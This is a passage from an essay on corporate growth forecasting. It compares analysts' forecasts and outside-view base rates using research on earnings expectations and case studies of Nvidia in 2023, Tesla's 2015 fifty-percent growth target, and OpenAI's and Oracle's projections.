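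### Why the highest forecasts fall short

In *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, La Porta (1996) showed that investors could profit by betting against extreme long-term growth forecasts. In his data for 1982 to 1991, the shares of companies with the lowest forecasts returned about 20 percentage points a year more than those with the highest.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, used forecasts from 1981 to 2015 to sort companies by expected long-term earnings growth into ten groups of roughly 240 each. Analysts expected the top group's earnings to grow by about 39% a year. Over the next five years, those earnings grew by an average of 11% a year, compared with 8% for all other companies. Stocks in the top group returned 3%, compared with 15% for the bottom group.

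Analysts had forecast growth of roughly 14% for those others and about 25 points more for the top group, but the top group grew only 3 points faster. That is about an eighth of the expected lead, far less than the 0.42 slope across Chan and colleagues' groups would imply. This comparison leaves out companies that made a loss at the start or end of the five years, including the nearly one-third of the top group that started with one.

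These figures also count against the defence that a very high point forecast may be the true average of an unusual company's possible outcomes. Bordalo and colleagues compared the average forecast with the average result for more than 200 such companies a year, and the two would have matched if the forecasts had been sound.

Their explanation is that analysts overestimate the share of rare, exceptional companies, or "Googles", in the top group. Such companies really are more common there. The right tail of actual growth is fatter than elsewhere, and growth above 40% a year is the outcome that most distinguishes the top group from other companies. A run of strong earnings makes such growth more likely, so analysts are right to raise their forecasts. But they raise them too far because Googles come to mind too easily and they forget how rare these companies are. A doctor makes the same mistake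 by concluding from a positive test for a rare disease that the patient is probably ill, when the test has only raised a tiny probability to a small one.

Bordalo and colleagues put this into a formula. The share of a group that an analyst believes to be of some type is proportional to

true share × (true share ÷ share in the comparison group)^θ

When θ is zero, the analyst is accurate. The comparison group represents what the analyst would have expected without the recent news, and companies outside the top group can serve as the comparison.

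Suppose 10% of companies in the top group and 2% of companies outside it are future stars that will grow by 40% a year, and all other companies will grow by 8%. Average growth is then 11.2% in the top group and 8.6% outside it, close to the actual figures. With θ at 0.9, the stars in the top group get a weight of 0.10 × 5^0.9 = 0.43, and its ordinary companies get 0.90 × (0.90 ÷ 0.98)^0.9 = 0.83. The analyst therefore believes that 0.43 ÷ (0.43 + 0.83), or 34%, of the group are stars, and forecasts average growth of about 19%.

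Bordalo and colleagues estimated the value of 0.9 by fitting it to how persistent earnings are and how forecast errors follow forecast revisions. It implies that analysts react about twice as strongly to news as they should. But the full model produces an average forecast of 22.5% for the top group, against the actual 39%, and average growth of 9.8%, against the actual 11%, so it accounts for a little under half of the excess of forecasts over growth. It also predicts that analysts are too pessimistic about the companies with the lowest forecasts, although they are too optimistic about those as well. Bordalo and colleagues attribute part of the remainder to analysts being too optimistic about companies in general.

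A second explanation for the optimism is that an analyst's employer may earn trading commissions and investment banking fees from the companies the analyst praises. Chan and colleagues point out that in mid-2001 the average long-term forecast was about 18% for American companies and 11% for companies of similar size elsewhere, where they believed the ties between analysts and bankers were looser. Incentives alone would not explain the share prices, though. Shares in the top group did badly around earnings announcements in the years after the forecasts, which would not have happened if investors had seen through the forecasts.

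Bordalo and colleagues tested whether analysts simply extrapolate, raising forecasts after good surprises and cutting them after bad ones. They measured how long-term forecasts changed between one annual earnings announcement and the next. Forecasts for the top group fell by an average of 2.6 points, and they fell even for companies whose earnings beat expectations. Mechanical extrapolation can't explain cuts after good news, but they fit analysts who know that growth fades and whose earlier excitement is wearing off.

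An outside-view forecaster can use analysts' forecasts to choose the reference class. For a company that analysts expect to grow 39%, the class is other companies with similarly high forecasts. Those companies grew 11% on average, not much more than the rest, but they were more likely to be among the few that grew very fast and slightly more likely to grow slowly. This record supports a modest point forecast with a wide range.

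### Where analysts do better than statistics

Much of what analysts know beyond a company's past accounts, such as its orders and prices, concerns the near future. In Chan and colleagues' data, median earnings growth in the first year after the forecast was 18.3% for the group with the highest forecasts and 5.1% for the group with the lowest. This gap of 13.2 points was most of the 16.4-point gap that analysts had forecast, but over five years the gap was only 7.5 points a year.

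de Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, compared analysts' earnings forecasts with statistical ones at several horizons. Analysts were more accurate at short horizons and less accurate at longer ones. The difference in average squared error has three parts:

analysts' error − statistical error = bias² + variance of noise − value of analysts' extra information

Bias is the average amount by which forecasts are too high or too low, and noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Analysts beat the formula when their extra information reduces squared error by more than their bias and noise increase it. Suppose the information reduces squared error by 60, and analysts have a bias of 3 points and noise with a standard deviation of 5. Bias and noise add 9 + 25 = 34, so the analysts beat the formula. If at a longer horizon the information reduces squared error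 by 20, the bias is 6 and the noise is 8, then bias and noise add 36 + 64 = 100, and the analysts do much worse than the formula. Averaging 16 analysts with independent noise would cut the 64 to 4, but the 36 from their shared bias would still exceed the 20 gained from their information.

In their 2021 working paper, de Silva and Thesmar found that the value of analysts' information was the same at every horizon, while bias and noise grew steadily. In the version published in 2024, bias and noise still grow strongly with the horizon, but the information advantage also fades quickly. If that advantage lasted, removing the bias and noise from a long-term forecast would make it better than the statistical forecast, but if the advantage has mostly gone, a good correction will end up close to the statistical forecast.

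One explanation for why bias and noise grow with the forecast horizon is that forecasters mix careful reasoning with a rough default guess. Careful reasoning becomes less accurate as the horizon lengthens, so forecasters lean more on the default, which is biased and varies from person to person. This would also explain why analysts disagree more about the distant future.

Bordalo and colleagues found that analysts overreact in long-term growth forecasts, with some evidence that they underreact when forecasting earnings one or two years ahead. Their test compares the latest revision of a forecast with its later error. If analysts had raised a long-term forecast by 10 points over three years, growth over the next five years fell short of the new forecast by about 3 points more than it would have without the revision. When the revision was made over one year and growth was measured over the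 next three, the extra shortfall was about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Noise can produce a negative slope without any overreaction. An analyst whose forecast is accidentally 5 points too high today will appear to have revised upwards and then to have been too optimistic. Suppose each forecast contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the news between forecasts has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of the revisions is then 100 + 25 + 25 = 150, and the noise adds −25 to the covariance between revision and error. The slope is −25 ÷ 150, or −0.17, although the analyst weighs all the news correctly. De Silva and Thesmar show that noise growing with the horizon can by itself turn the slope from positive to negative.

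Independent noise alone does not seem to explain Bordalo and colleagues' estimates. News accumulates over a longer window while independent noise does not, so noise should produce a weaker slope over three years than over one. Instead, the slope for growth over the next five years strengthens from −0.20 for one-year revisions to −0.31 for three-year revisions. Noise that persists for years could still explain part of this pattern.

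Noise and overreaction both call for moving an extreme forecast towards the average, so someone who only needs to know whether a forecast is too extreme has little need to tell them apart. Overreaction does give an extra reason to shrink forecasts that have risen a long way. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts put too much weight on their private information when forecasting earnings, and more so when their forecast was above the consensus. This is a reason to shrink a single analyst's high forecast more than the consensus, in addition to the fact that averaging cancels out some individual errors.

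### Sales growth lasts longer than earnings growth

Chan and colleagues also measured how often companies sustain growth, using sales and earnings of about 2,900 American companies a year from 1951 to 1998. They counted the companies that grew faster than the median several years in a row. If growth were independent from year to year, half would beat the median for one year, a quarter for two, and about 3 in 100 for five.

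| Above-median growth in every one of | Expected by chance | Sales | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.5% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| 5 years | 3.1% | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 more years, after 5 such years | 3.1% | 13.7% | 5.1% |

Streaks in earnings growth were about as common as expected by chance. The 5.1% in the last row is one company a year more than expected. But streaks in sales growth were twice as common as chance over five years and about nine times as common over ten. Companies that had beaten the median for five years were more than four times as likely to do it for another five as they would have been by chance. Amazon's long record of outgrowing its reference class was therefore better evidence for a high sales forecast than a similar record in earnings would have been. Most companies with a five-year streak still failed to repeat it, however.

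Competition may explain why sales growth persists more than earnings growth. A company can keep its sales rising by cutting prices, opening stores or offering easier credit, but all of these reduce profit margins. Chan and colleagues conclude that an investor's odds of finding the next great growth stock are like those of calling coin tosses. That comparison is fair for streaks of earnings growth but too pessimistic for sales growth. Even for earnings, the companies with the highest forecasts grew faster than those with the lowest.

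Chan and colleagues also tried to predict growth from nine variables at once, including past sales growth, spending on research and development, dividend yield and the analysts' long-term earnings forecast. Over five years, the nine together explained 11.75% of the variation in sales growth and 3.1% of the variation in earnings growth. The square roots of these figures give correlations of about 0.34 and 0.18. Both somewhat overstate the variables' predictive power, because they fitted the formula to the same outcomes it was predicting. The earnings forecast was a better guide to sales than to earnings. With the other variables held constant, an extra 10 points of forecast earnings growth went with 1.5 points a year of extra sales growth over five years, but with only 0.7 points of extra earnings growth, which could easily be chance.

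The correlations allow a rough check on how extreme the earnings forecasts should have been. The middle 80% of companies had five-year earnings growth between about −10% and 30% a year, a range of 41 points. The median forecasts for the highest and lowest groups, which fall at roughly the same percentiles among the forecasts, were 16.4 points apart, or 0.4 times that range. For sound forecasts, this ratio equals the correlation with outcomes, but the nine variables' correlation with outcomes was only 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by 0.4 gives 0.45, the share of a forecast's distance from the average that should be kept. This is close to the 0.42 calculated directly from the five groups.

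Sales forecasts need a smaller correction. Over three years, Chan and colleagues' variables had a correlation of about 0.31 with sales growth. That is close to the 0.3 assumed earlier for the consensus sales forecasts in *The Base Rate Book*, which gave a share to keep of about 0.7. The two samples differ, since one covers American companies' sales per share and the other covers the total sales of the world's largest companies. Analysts may also know more than the nine variables contain, in which case the share should be higher. On these figures, an analyst who expects a company's sales to grow 10 points a year faster than its class should usually cut that lead to about 7 points, and cut the same lead in earnings growth to about 4.

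## Nvidia, 2023: forecasts close to history that were far too low

Moving a forecast towards the average of its reference class helps only if the forecast is too far from that average. In early 2023, analysts' forecasts for Nvidia were too close to it. Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics chips, which are used for video games and for training and running AI models. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2024 is roughly calendar 2023.

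### An unremarkable forecast

NVIDIA (2023) reported sales of $26.97 billion for fiscal 2023, the same as the year before. Sales in the last quarter were $6.05 billion, down 21%. The company's guidance for the following quarter was $6.5 billion, give or take 2%, and the consensus was $6.51 billion, according to Zacks' *Is a Beat Likely for NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) in Q1 Earnings?* Just before the first-quarter results, analysts described demand as weak. Zacks pointed to falling sales of gaming chips and fewer orders from Chinese data centers.

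Analysts on average expected Nvidia's sales to grow 12.3% to $30.29 billion in fiscal 2024, according to ValueSpectrum's *Analysts* (2023), published the day before Nvidia's May results. They were already assuming a recovery. They expected sales of $6.52 billion in the first quarter and $7.15 billion in the second, so reaching the full-year forecast would take an average of about $8.3 billion in each of the last two quarters, 37% more than Nvidia had sold in its latest reported quarter.

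The table shows where this forecast falls among one-year growth rates for all US firms (from Theising and colleagues) and for large companies with starting sales of $12 billion to $25 billion (from Mauboussin and colleagues). That sales range is in 2015 dollars, and Nvidia's sales were about $22 billion in the same dollars. Both sets of growth rates are adjusted for inflation, which was about 4% in 2023, so the last column is the fairer comparison.

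| Reference class | Median growth | Cases above 45% growth | Percentile of 12.3% | Percentile of 8.0% (net of inflation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US firms | 4.9% | 11.6% | 66 | 57 |
| Sales of $12–25 billion | 3.4% | 2.6% | 79 | 68 |

Nobody checking the forecast against history would have objected to it. The usual correction for sales forecasts, which keeps about 0.7 of the forecast's distance from the class average of 5.8%, would have lowered it from 8.0% to 7.3%. That change would have been in the wrong direction but too small to matter.

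### The guidance and the two years that followed

In May 2023, Nvidia reported first-quarter sales of $7.19 billion and forecast $11 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending in July (NVIDIA, 2023). The forecast was 54% higher than the $7.15 billion Wall Street had expected for the July quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Nvidia's shares rose almost 25% in after-hours trading (Gordon, 2023).

The consensus for the year had risen to $44.43 billion by the day before the August results, according to ValueSpectrum's *Analysts are counting on record year Nvidia* (2023). NVIDIA (2024) reported $60.92 billion, twice what analysts had expected in May.

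| | Sales in fiscal 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus the day before the May results | $30.3 billion | 12% |
| May guidance, with no growth after July | $40.2 billion | 49% |
| Consensus the day before the August results | $44.4 billion | 65% |
| Actual | $60.9 billion | 126% |

Sales then more than doubled again. NVIDIA (2025) reported $130.5 billion for fiscal 2025, an increase of 114%.

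Nvidia's growth of 126% was about 117% after inflation. Among all US firms, this was above the 88th percentile but below the 97.5th (206% growth). It looks only moderately unusual because that group includes many tiny firms. Among companies of Nvidia's size, only 176 of 6,738 cases had growth above 45%, so Nvidia's growth was above the 97th percentile. The table puts all 176 in one band, so it doesn't show how many doubled their sales.

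### Why both views missed it

The rush to buy AI chips followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In Nvidia's size class, 2.6% of cases grew by more than 45%, but past growth rates could not have identified Nvidia as the next one, because neither its own record nor those of similar companies reflected the new demand.

The analysts' inside view should have been able to catch what the reference class missed, but they relied heavily on recent sales and the company's guidance, which both lagged behind demand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2023 that new demand had become very steep in January and that the company had bought much more supply for the second half of the year. Those chips would show up in sales only months later. Nvidia's February guidance covered only the quarter to April, not the second half.

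According to Visible Alpha's *Nvidia (NVDA) Earnings Preview*, analysts in January 2023 expected Nvidia's data center business to have sales of $4.9 billion in the quarter ending a year later. Its actual sales that quarter were $18.4 billion.

An outside view built on past growth and an inside view built on recent sales will tend to make the same mistake when something new happens. Suppose that two forecasts have the same typical error, s, and that their errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is

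s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Averaging two forecasts cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by less than 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, the second forecast is almost useless as a check on the first.

Agreement between the two views also couldn't change the probability that demand was about to surge, because the consensus would have been near the 68th percentile of the size class either way. The analysts had no information about a surge, and the class's history contained none. As with 3M, the agreement meant only that the forecast did not depend on anything rare.

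Before the guidance, investors were already paying for far more growth than the 12% that analysts forecast for the year. Nvidia's share price had risen 109% in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE, and stood at about 67 times the year's expected earnings. This gap was a reason to look harder at demand, because the share price reflected the opinions of people who were not all working from Nvidia's latest quarter. A skeptic still had good grounds to dismiss it, because investors have often paid too much for companies with high expected growth.

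### Revising after the guidance

Once Nvidia had published its guidance, growth rates in its size class were a poor guide to the full year. Nvidia would have finished at the class median, with sales of about $29 billion including inflation, only if it had sold $5.4 billion in each of the last two quarters, half of what it had just forecast for the quarter to July. If quarterly sales had stayed at that forecast for the rest of the year, annual sales would have risen 49%, or about 43% after inflation, a faster rate than 97% of companies in the class achieved.

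In Kahneman and Tversky's rule, the correlation to use between a company's guidance for a quarter already under way and its actual sales is close to 1. For the two quarters after that, base rates were still useful for estimating how sales might change from the new level of $11 billion.

Analysts were therefore right to move their forecasts away from the base rate, and they did so quickly, but not far enough. Between May and August they raised the consensus for the year by $14.1 billion. Matching the actual result would have taken an increase of $30.6 billion. The August consensus, minus the first quarter's sales and the guidance for the second, left about $13.1 billion for each of the last two quarters. The next day, Nvidia reported that it had already sold $13.5 billion in the second quarter, which ended in July. It went on to sell $18.1 billion in the third and $22.1 billion in the fourth.

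Forecasts for a single quarter, made shortly before the results, were much closer, but they were also too low in all four quarters below.

| Quarter ending | Consensus shortly before the results | Reported sales | Reported above consensus by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $6.52 billion | $7.19 billion | 10% |
| January 2024 | $20.5 billion | $22.1 billion | 8% |
| April 2024 | $24.5 billion | $26.0 billion | 6% |
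| January 2025 | $38.3 billion | $39.3 billion | 3% |

The consensus figures come from SiliconANGLE, Visible Alpha, Ma (2024) and Fortune (2025). S&P Global (2025) found that Nvidia beat the consensus by more than 10% in three of the four quarters of fiscal 2024, and by less in fiscal 2025 as its growth slowed.

If analysts had used all the available evidence, their forecasts should not have stayed too low for so long. The run of misses fits the earlier finding that analysts react too little to news about the near future. But Nvidia is famous because it kept surprising people, and any company chosen for that reason will show such a run. Part of the gap may also come from Nvidia deliberately giving low guidance that it was confident of beating. Analysts stayed close to the guidance even after a year of surprises. For the quarter to April 2024, Nvidia forecast $24.0 billion and the consensus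 was only 2% higher.

Analysts did improve at anticipating Nvidia's guidance. In May 2024, Nvidia forecast $28 billion for the next quarter when analysts had expected $26.8 billion, according to King (2024), in *Nvidia shares jump 4% as the AI boom fuels another blockbuster quarter*. The gap had shrunk from 54% to about 4%, although the company was still growing extremely fast. By then, the recent sales that analysts were working from included the new demand.

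### How rarely a large company doubles

The research group Epoch AI looked for American companies that more than doubled their sales in a single year from a base above $10 billion, in 2024 dollars. It excluded growth that came mainly from mergers. Besides Nvidia's two years, it found only two examples. The drugmaker Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 after launching a new treatment for hepatitis C, and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 when natural gas prices spiked.

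The list may be incomplete, because Epoch AI had no complete database and relied largely on answers from AI models, with some checks by hand. Even so, such years are very rare. Mauboussin and Callahan count more than 16,400 five-year periods since 1950 in which an American public company started with sales of at least $6.5 billion. The number of single years that began with sales above $10 billion is probably around 10,000, so a doubling would happen roughly once in 2,500 such years. If Epoch AI missed as many cases as it found, the rate would still be below one in a thousand.

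With odds that long, a doubling becomes probable only given evidence thousands of times more likely to appear if a doubling is coming than if it isn't. In early 2023, a general belief that AI would be important was far weaker evidence than that, because many companies could have made a similar case. Guidance for sales to rise by more than half in one quarter was much stronger evidence, because a company almost never gives such guidance unless it already has the orders.

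Sales at both Gilead and Cheniere leveled off and then declined in the two years after doubling. A forecaster who used them as the reference class for Nvidia's fiscal 2025 would have expected flat sales of about $61 billion, less than half of the actual $130.5 billion. But two companies are far too few for a base rate, and their growth had different causes from Nvidia's. Gilead's drug cured patients, who then no longer needed it, and Cheniere's sales depended on a price that could fall as fast as it had risen.

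A larger class would have given a better forecast, though still one that was much too low. Using the 0.30 correlation between one year's growth and the next to move Nvidia's 117% towards the 3.6% average for companies with sales above $25 billion gives

3.6 + 0.3 × (117 − 3.6) = 38%

after inflation. Mauboussin and colleagues capped the most extreme growth rates before calculating that correlation, so applying it to a company that has just doubled is a stretch. A calculation from Nvidia's own figures gives a similar answer. Four quarters at the latest level of $22.1 billion would come to $88.4 billion, an increase of 45% with no further growth at all.

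Both calculations gave a forecaster good reason to expect another exceptional year, but not another doubling. Nvidia's sales kept growing afterwards. NVIDIA (2026) reported sales of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026, up 106% from a year earlier and more than three times its sales in all of fiscal 2023.

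## Tesla, 2015 to 2025: a target of 50% growth a year for ten years

Analysts' forecasts for Nvidia looked ordinary by historical standards but proved far too low. In contrast, Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric carmaker Tesla, described a target in 2015 of 50% growth a year for ten years, which no company of Tesla's size had ever achieved. We can now compare both his numbers and the doubts about them with ten years of results.

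### What Musk said

On 11 February 2015, Musk told investors how Tesla, then worth about $25 billion, could be worth $700 billion by 2025, as much as Apple was at the time. According to CNNMoney's *Elon Musk's 'insane' call* (2015), he started from sales of about $6 billion in 2015, which analysts also expected, and assumed growth of 50% a year for ten years. The rest is arithmetic:

- Sales in 2025 would be $6 billion × 1.5¹⁰ = $346 billion.
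- With a profit margin of 10%, profit would be $34.6 billion.
- At 20 times earnings, the company would be worth $692 billion.

Sources differ on the growth rate Musk gave. Snyder (2015), in *Here's what people are saying about Tesla's Elon Musk*, quotes him as saying 30%, while Quartz's *Elon Musk is right* gives 50%. Only 50% fits the rest of his calculation, because at 30% sales would reach just $83 billion after ten years. Business Standard's *All the cars in China* notes that at 30% Tesla would take more than 15 years to reach a market value of $700 billion.

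Musk hedged. "I'm not saying they're true or that they will occur," he told the investors, before adding that he would bet on it.

### Why companies set targets

An analyst's forecast is meant to be an average of the possible outcomes, but a chief executive's target may be a goal that the company has only a small chance of reaching. The executive may also have reasons for announcing it that have nothing to do with accuracy.

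Lovallo and Kahneman argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003 that executives' plans are usually too rosy because the executives are honestly over-optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of planning, replied in a published comment, *Delusions of Success* (2003), that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. In his study of 70 years of transport projects, urban rail lines cost 45% more than forecast on average and attracted about half the expected passengers. These errors did not shrink over the decades, though they should have if forecasters were honest and learned from experience. He thought forecasts for dot-com companies going public were much the same.

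The argument from learning is not conclusive, since a planner may wait ten years to find out how one forecast turned out. But Flyvbjerg also interviewed forecasters, who confirmed the political pressure. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) later treated optimism and deception as complementary explanations. Honest optimism can explain why more than 80% of start-ups in one analysis missed their market-share targets. Deception is more likely when someone is competing for other people's money or approval.

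Base rates give someone who set a target out of honest optimism a reason to revise it, but not someone who set it as a sales pitch. Investors can apply base rates to the target without knowing why it was set.

Musk had a reason to promote Tesla's prospects, because a higher share price would let the company raise the same sum by issuing fewer shares. Tesla spent $1.6 billion on factories, equipment and stores in 2015, about 40% of its sales, and Snyder quotes him hoping to pay for growth without much "dilution", meaning without issuing many new shares. But Musk stated every assumption openly, and in 2013 he had described Tesla's valuation as "more than we deserve", which suggests he was not intent only on raising the share price. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the target he believed.

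Unlike a rail forecast, a company's growth target can also help bring about the growth, because investors who believe in it will provide cheap capital for the factories that make it possible.

### The record of similar companies

Mauboussin and colleagues used Musk's target to show how the outside view works. They drew their reference class from the same inflation-adjusted data on the world's largest companies, using the 3,898 ten-year cases with starting sales of $4.5 billion to $7 billion.

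| Growth per year over ten years | Cases |
|---|---|
| Below 0% | 811 |
| 0% to 10% | 2,625 |
| 10% to 20% | 403 |
| 20% to 25% | 33 |
| 25% to 30% | 20 |
| 30% to 35% | 6 |
| Above 35% | 0 |

The median growth rate was 3.7% a year and the mean was 3.9%. With inflation at 2%, Musk's target of 50% a year was about 47% in real terms, far above the fastest case.

The reference class is global, and the six cases may be overlapping periods from fewer than six companies. CFA Institute's *For Better Valuations, Avoid These Five Behavioral Mistakes* (2017), a summary of a talk by Mauboussin, instead describes the six as firms and the record as that of American public companies. It advises investors to treat the target as salesmanship and discount it.

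Apple's sales grew from $6.2 billion in its 2003 financial year to $170.9 billion in 2013, or 39% a year before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, Tesla's sales would have grown from $6 billion to about $165 billion in 2025, less than half of the target. Business Standard nevertheless thought Apple had shown that growth of 50% a year for ten years was possible.

The target also required Tesla to keep growing by 50% a year after it had become very large. On Musk's path, sales would reach about $46 billion in 2020 and then grow at that rate for another five years. Of 4,472 five-year cases that began with sales above $25 billion, only one had sales growth of more than 45% a year.

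### What happened

Tesla missed the $6 billion starting level within a year. Tesla (2016) reported sales of $4.05 billion for 2015. By the company's own measure, which counted in full some cars that accounting rules treated as leased, sales were $5.29 billion, still 12% short.

The table compares Musk's target path with actual sales. The sales figures for 2020 and 2022 come from trillonaci's investment newsletter *Tesla Inc*, and the later ones come from Tesla's *Segment Reporting and Information about Geographic Areas*.

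| Year | Musk's path | Actual sales | Actual as a share of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $6.0 billion | $4.05 billion | 67% |
| 2020 | $45.6 billion | $31.5 billion | 69% |
| 2022 | $102.5 billion | $81.5 billion | 80% |
| 2023 | $153.8 billion | $96.8 billion | 63% |
| 2024 | $230.7 billion | $97.7 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $346.0 billion | $94.8 billion | 27% |

From its actual 2015 level, Tesla's revenue grew by 54% a year until 2022, faster than the target rate, and was closer to Musk's path in 2022 than in 2015. Over the next three years it grew by only 5% a year. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla needed several rounds of large price cuts to sell 38% more vehicles in 2023, and its revenue rose by only 19%. In January 2024 Musk warned that growth in vehicle sales would be "notably lower" that year. Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) shows that revenue fell by $2.86 billion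 in 2025, when the company delivered 1.64 million vehicles.

Over the whole decade, Tesla's sales grew by 37% a year, or about 33% after inflation. Its actual 2015 sales put it in the group of companies with starting sales of $3 billion to $4.5 billion. In only two of that group's 3,822 ten-year cases did sales grow by more than 30% a year, so Tesla's growth was about as fast as any on record for a company of its size.

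### Which view was closer

The median growth rate in Mauboussin and colleagues' reference class, plus 2% for inflation, gives a forecast of 5.8% a year. Starting from the same $6 billion, the forecast for 2025 sales would have been about $10.5 billion. The table compares that forecast with Musk's target. Actual growth from $6 billion was 32% a year.

| | Musk's target | Class median |
|---|---|---|
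| Sales in 2025 | $346 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Error in dollars | $251 billion too high | $84 billion too low |
| Error in yearly growth | 18 points too high | 26 points too low |
| Error as a ratio | 3.6 times too high | 9 times too low |

The class median was closer to Tesla's actual sales in dollars, but the target was closer when measured by growth rate or ratio. Measuring errors in dollars favours low forecasts, because a forecast can be too high by any amount but can't be too low by more than the actual sales. A forecast that Tesla would sell nothing in 2025 would have missed by $95 billion, well under half of the target's error. Growth rates and ratios are therefore a fairer test of who understood the company's prospects. An investor who had paid a share price that assumed $346 billion of sales would care more about the dollars.

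About $113 billion of the $251 billion error came from assuming too high a starting revenue. Growth of 50% a year from the actual $4.05 billion would have given $233 billion. The other $138 billion came from growth slower than 50% a year.

Keeping only 0.7 of the target's distance from the class average, the share estimated earlier for sales forecasts, would have given growth of about 37% a year and sales of $138 billion. That is closer to the actual result than either the inside or the outside view on every measure. The accuracy is partly luck, because the 0.7 came from analysts' three-year forecasts, not chief executives' ambitions.

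### Too high is not the same as ordinary

In 2015, the historical record strongly supported the claim that Tesla would not grow by 50% a year for ten years, which turned out to be right. It gave much weaker support to the claim that Tesla would grow about as fast as other companies of its size, which was badly wrong. The two claims were easy to confuse, but growing by less than 50% a year includes every outcome from bankruptcy to 49% growth.

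A forecaster needed evidence about Tesla itself to choose among those outcomes. Its sales had grown by 59% in 2014, from $2.0 billion to $3.2 billion. Fewer than 5% of companies that size grew by more than 45% in a year. That one year made a decade of ordinary growth less likely for Tesla than for the class as a whole, though it didn't make another nine such years likely.

In *Tesla Growth*, Faber quotes Mauboussin saying that such growth might happen but "it certainly wouldn't be your base case". Mauboussin was objecting to using the target as a forecast, not making the second claim. But a sceptic who started from the class median, as *The Base Rate Book* suggests, and never looked for reasons to adjust it would have forecast 2025 sales of about $10.5 billion.

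Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought Tesla's shares were overpriced but still forecast fast growth. In *Return to the firing line*, Damodaran (2014) valued the shares at $110 to $115 when they were trading at $220. He calculated that the price made sense only if sales passed $150 billion within ten years, which he did not expect. He forecast that sales would grow 44% a year, from $2.0 billion in 2013 to $79.2 billion in the tenth year. Tesla's sales in 2023 were $96.8 billion, so his forecast was 18% too low.

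Other analysts also doubted the company's plans while forecasting very fast growth. Goldman Sachs had a base case of 284,000 cars in 2020 and 764,000 in 2025, according to Quartz's *What the world will look like if Elon Musk becomes the next Henry Ford*. It also modeled a case in which Tesla's cars spread as fast as the iPhone had. In December 2014, Greentech Media reported that the Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas expected 297,000 cars in 2020, 40% below the company's target of 500,000. In 2016 he lowered his forecast to 246,000, according to CleanTechnica's *Remember, Morgan Stanley’s Adam Jonas Predicted In 2016 Tesla Would Sell Only 246K Cars In 2020* (2019). Tesla delivered just under 500,000 cars in 2020.

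| Forecast | Forecast figure | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, 2014, sales in 2023 | $79.2 billion | $96.8 billion | 18% too low |
| Goldman Sachs base case, 2014, cars in 2020 | 284,000 | about 500,000 | 43% too low |
| Goldman Sachs base case, 2014, cars in 2025 | 764,000 | 1.64 million | 53% too low |
| Goldman Sachs iPhone scenario, 2014, cars in 2025 | 3.1 million | 1.64 million | 89% too high |
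| Morgan Stanley, 2014, cars in 2020 | 297,000 | about 500,000 | 41% too low |
| Morgan Stanley, 2016, cars in 2020 | 246,000 | about 500,000 | 51% too low |
| Tesla's target for cars in 2020 | 500,000 | about 500,000 | almost exact |

Even Morgan Stanley's 2014 forecast implied growth of about 45% a year for six years, from the roughly 32,000 cars Tesla delivered that year. In that forecast, Tesla was exceptional but still fell short of its own plans. The last row is also a reason not to dismiss every company target as salesmanship, since the same management whose target for 2025 was far too high was right about 2020.

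Comparing growth rates with history would have led a forecaster to reject Damodaran's forecast almost as firmly as Musk's. Damodaran's forecast required growth of about 42% a year after adjusting for 2% inflation, and only two of 3,659 ten-year cases with starting sales of $2 billion to $3 billion had grown by more than 40% a year. Yet Tesla's sales grew by 47% a year before inflation from 2013 to 2023. If Musk had applied his 50% growth rate to 2013 sales, his forecast for 2023 would have been only 20% too high.

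Comparing final sales with those of existing carmakers distinguished the two forecasts better than comparing growth rates did. Damodaran's $79.2 billion was a little more than the $65 billion he had taken as Audi's sales, so he was assuming Tesla would become a large carmaker. Musk's $346 billion was far above the roughly $240 billion that Volkswagen and Toyota, the largest carmakers, each sold in 2015. This comparison gave forecasters a good reason to prefer $79 billion to $346 billion, but no reason to prefer $10.5 billion to either.

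Someone who bet against Tesla's shares in 2015 because the sales target was implausible would have been right about the sales and lost money. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Said In 2015 Tesla Could Be Worth $700 Billion* notes that Tesla reached that value about five years early. Its sales in 2020 were less than a tenth of the $346 billion that was supposed to justify the $700 billion value, and its profit in 2025 was $3.79 billion instead of $34.6 billion. Investors were willing to pay far more than 20 times earnings.

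## OpenAI and Oracle's cloud business: projections beyond every precedent

Tesla missed a growth target that no company of its size had reached. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Oracle made projections even further beyond the record. OpenAI develops ChatGPT, and Oracle is a business software company that now also rents out computing power for AI. The projections run to 2029 and 2030, so for now forecasters can judge them only by the first year or two of results.

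### The projections and their reference classes

Mauboussin and Callahan compared both companies' projections with the sales growth of American public companies from 1950 to 2024. OpenAI had sales of $3.7 billion in 2024 and projected $145 billion for 2029, which is growth of 108% a year. It also projected $200 billion for 2030, which is growth of 72.7% a year from the $13 billion it expected for 2025. Oracle projected that its cloud infrastructure sales would grow from $10 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2025 to $166 billion in fiscal 2030, or 75% a year.

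| Projection | Growth per year | Starting sales of the reference class | Five-year cases | Cases that grew as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2029 | 108% | $2–5 billion | 18,897 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2030 | 72.7% | $10–15 billion | almost 3,700 | 0 |
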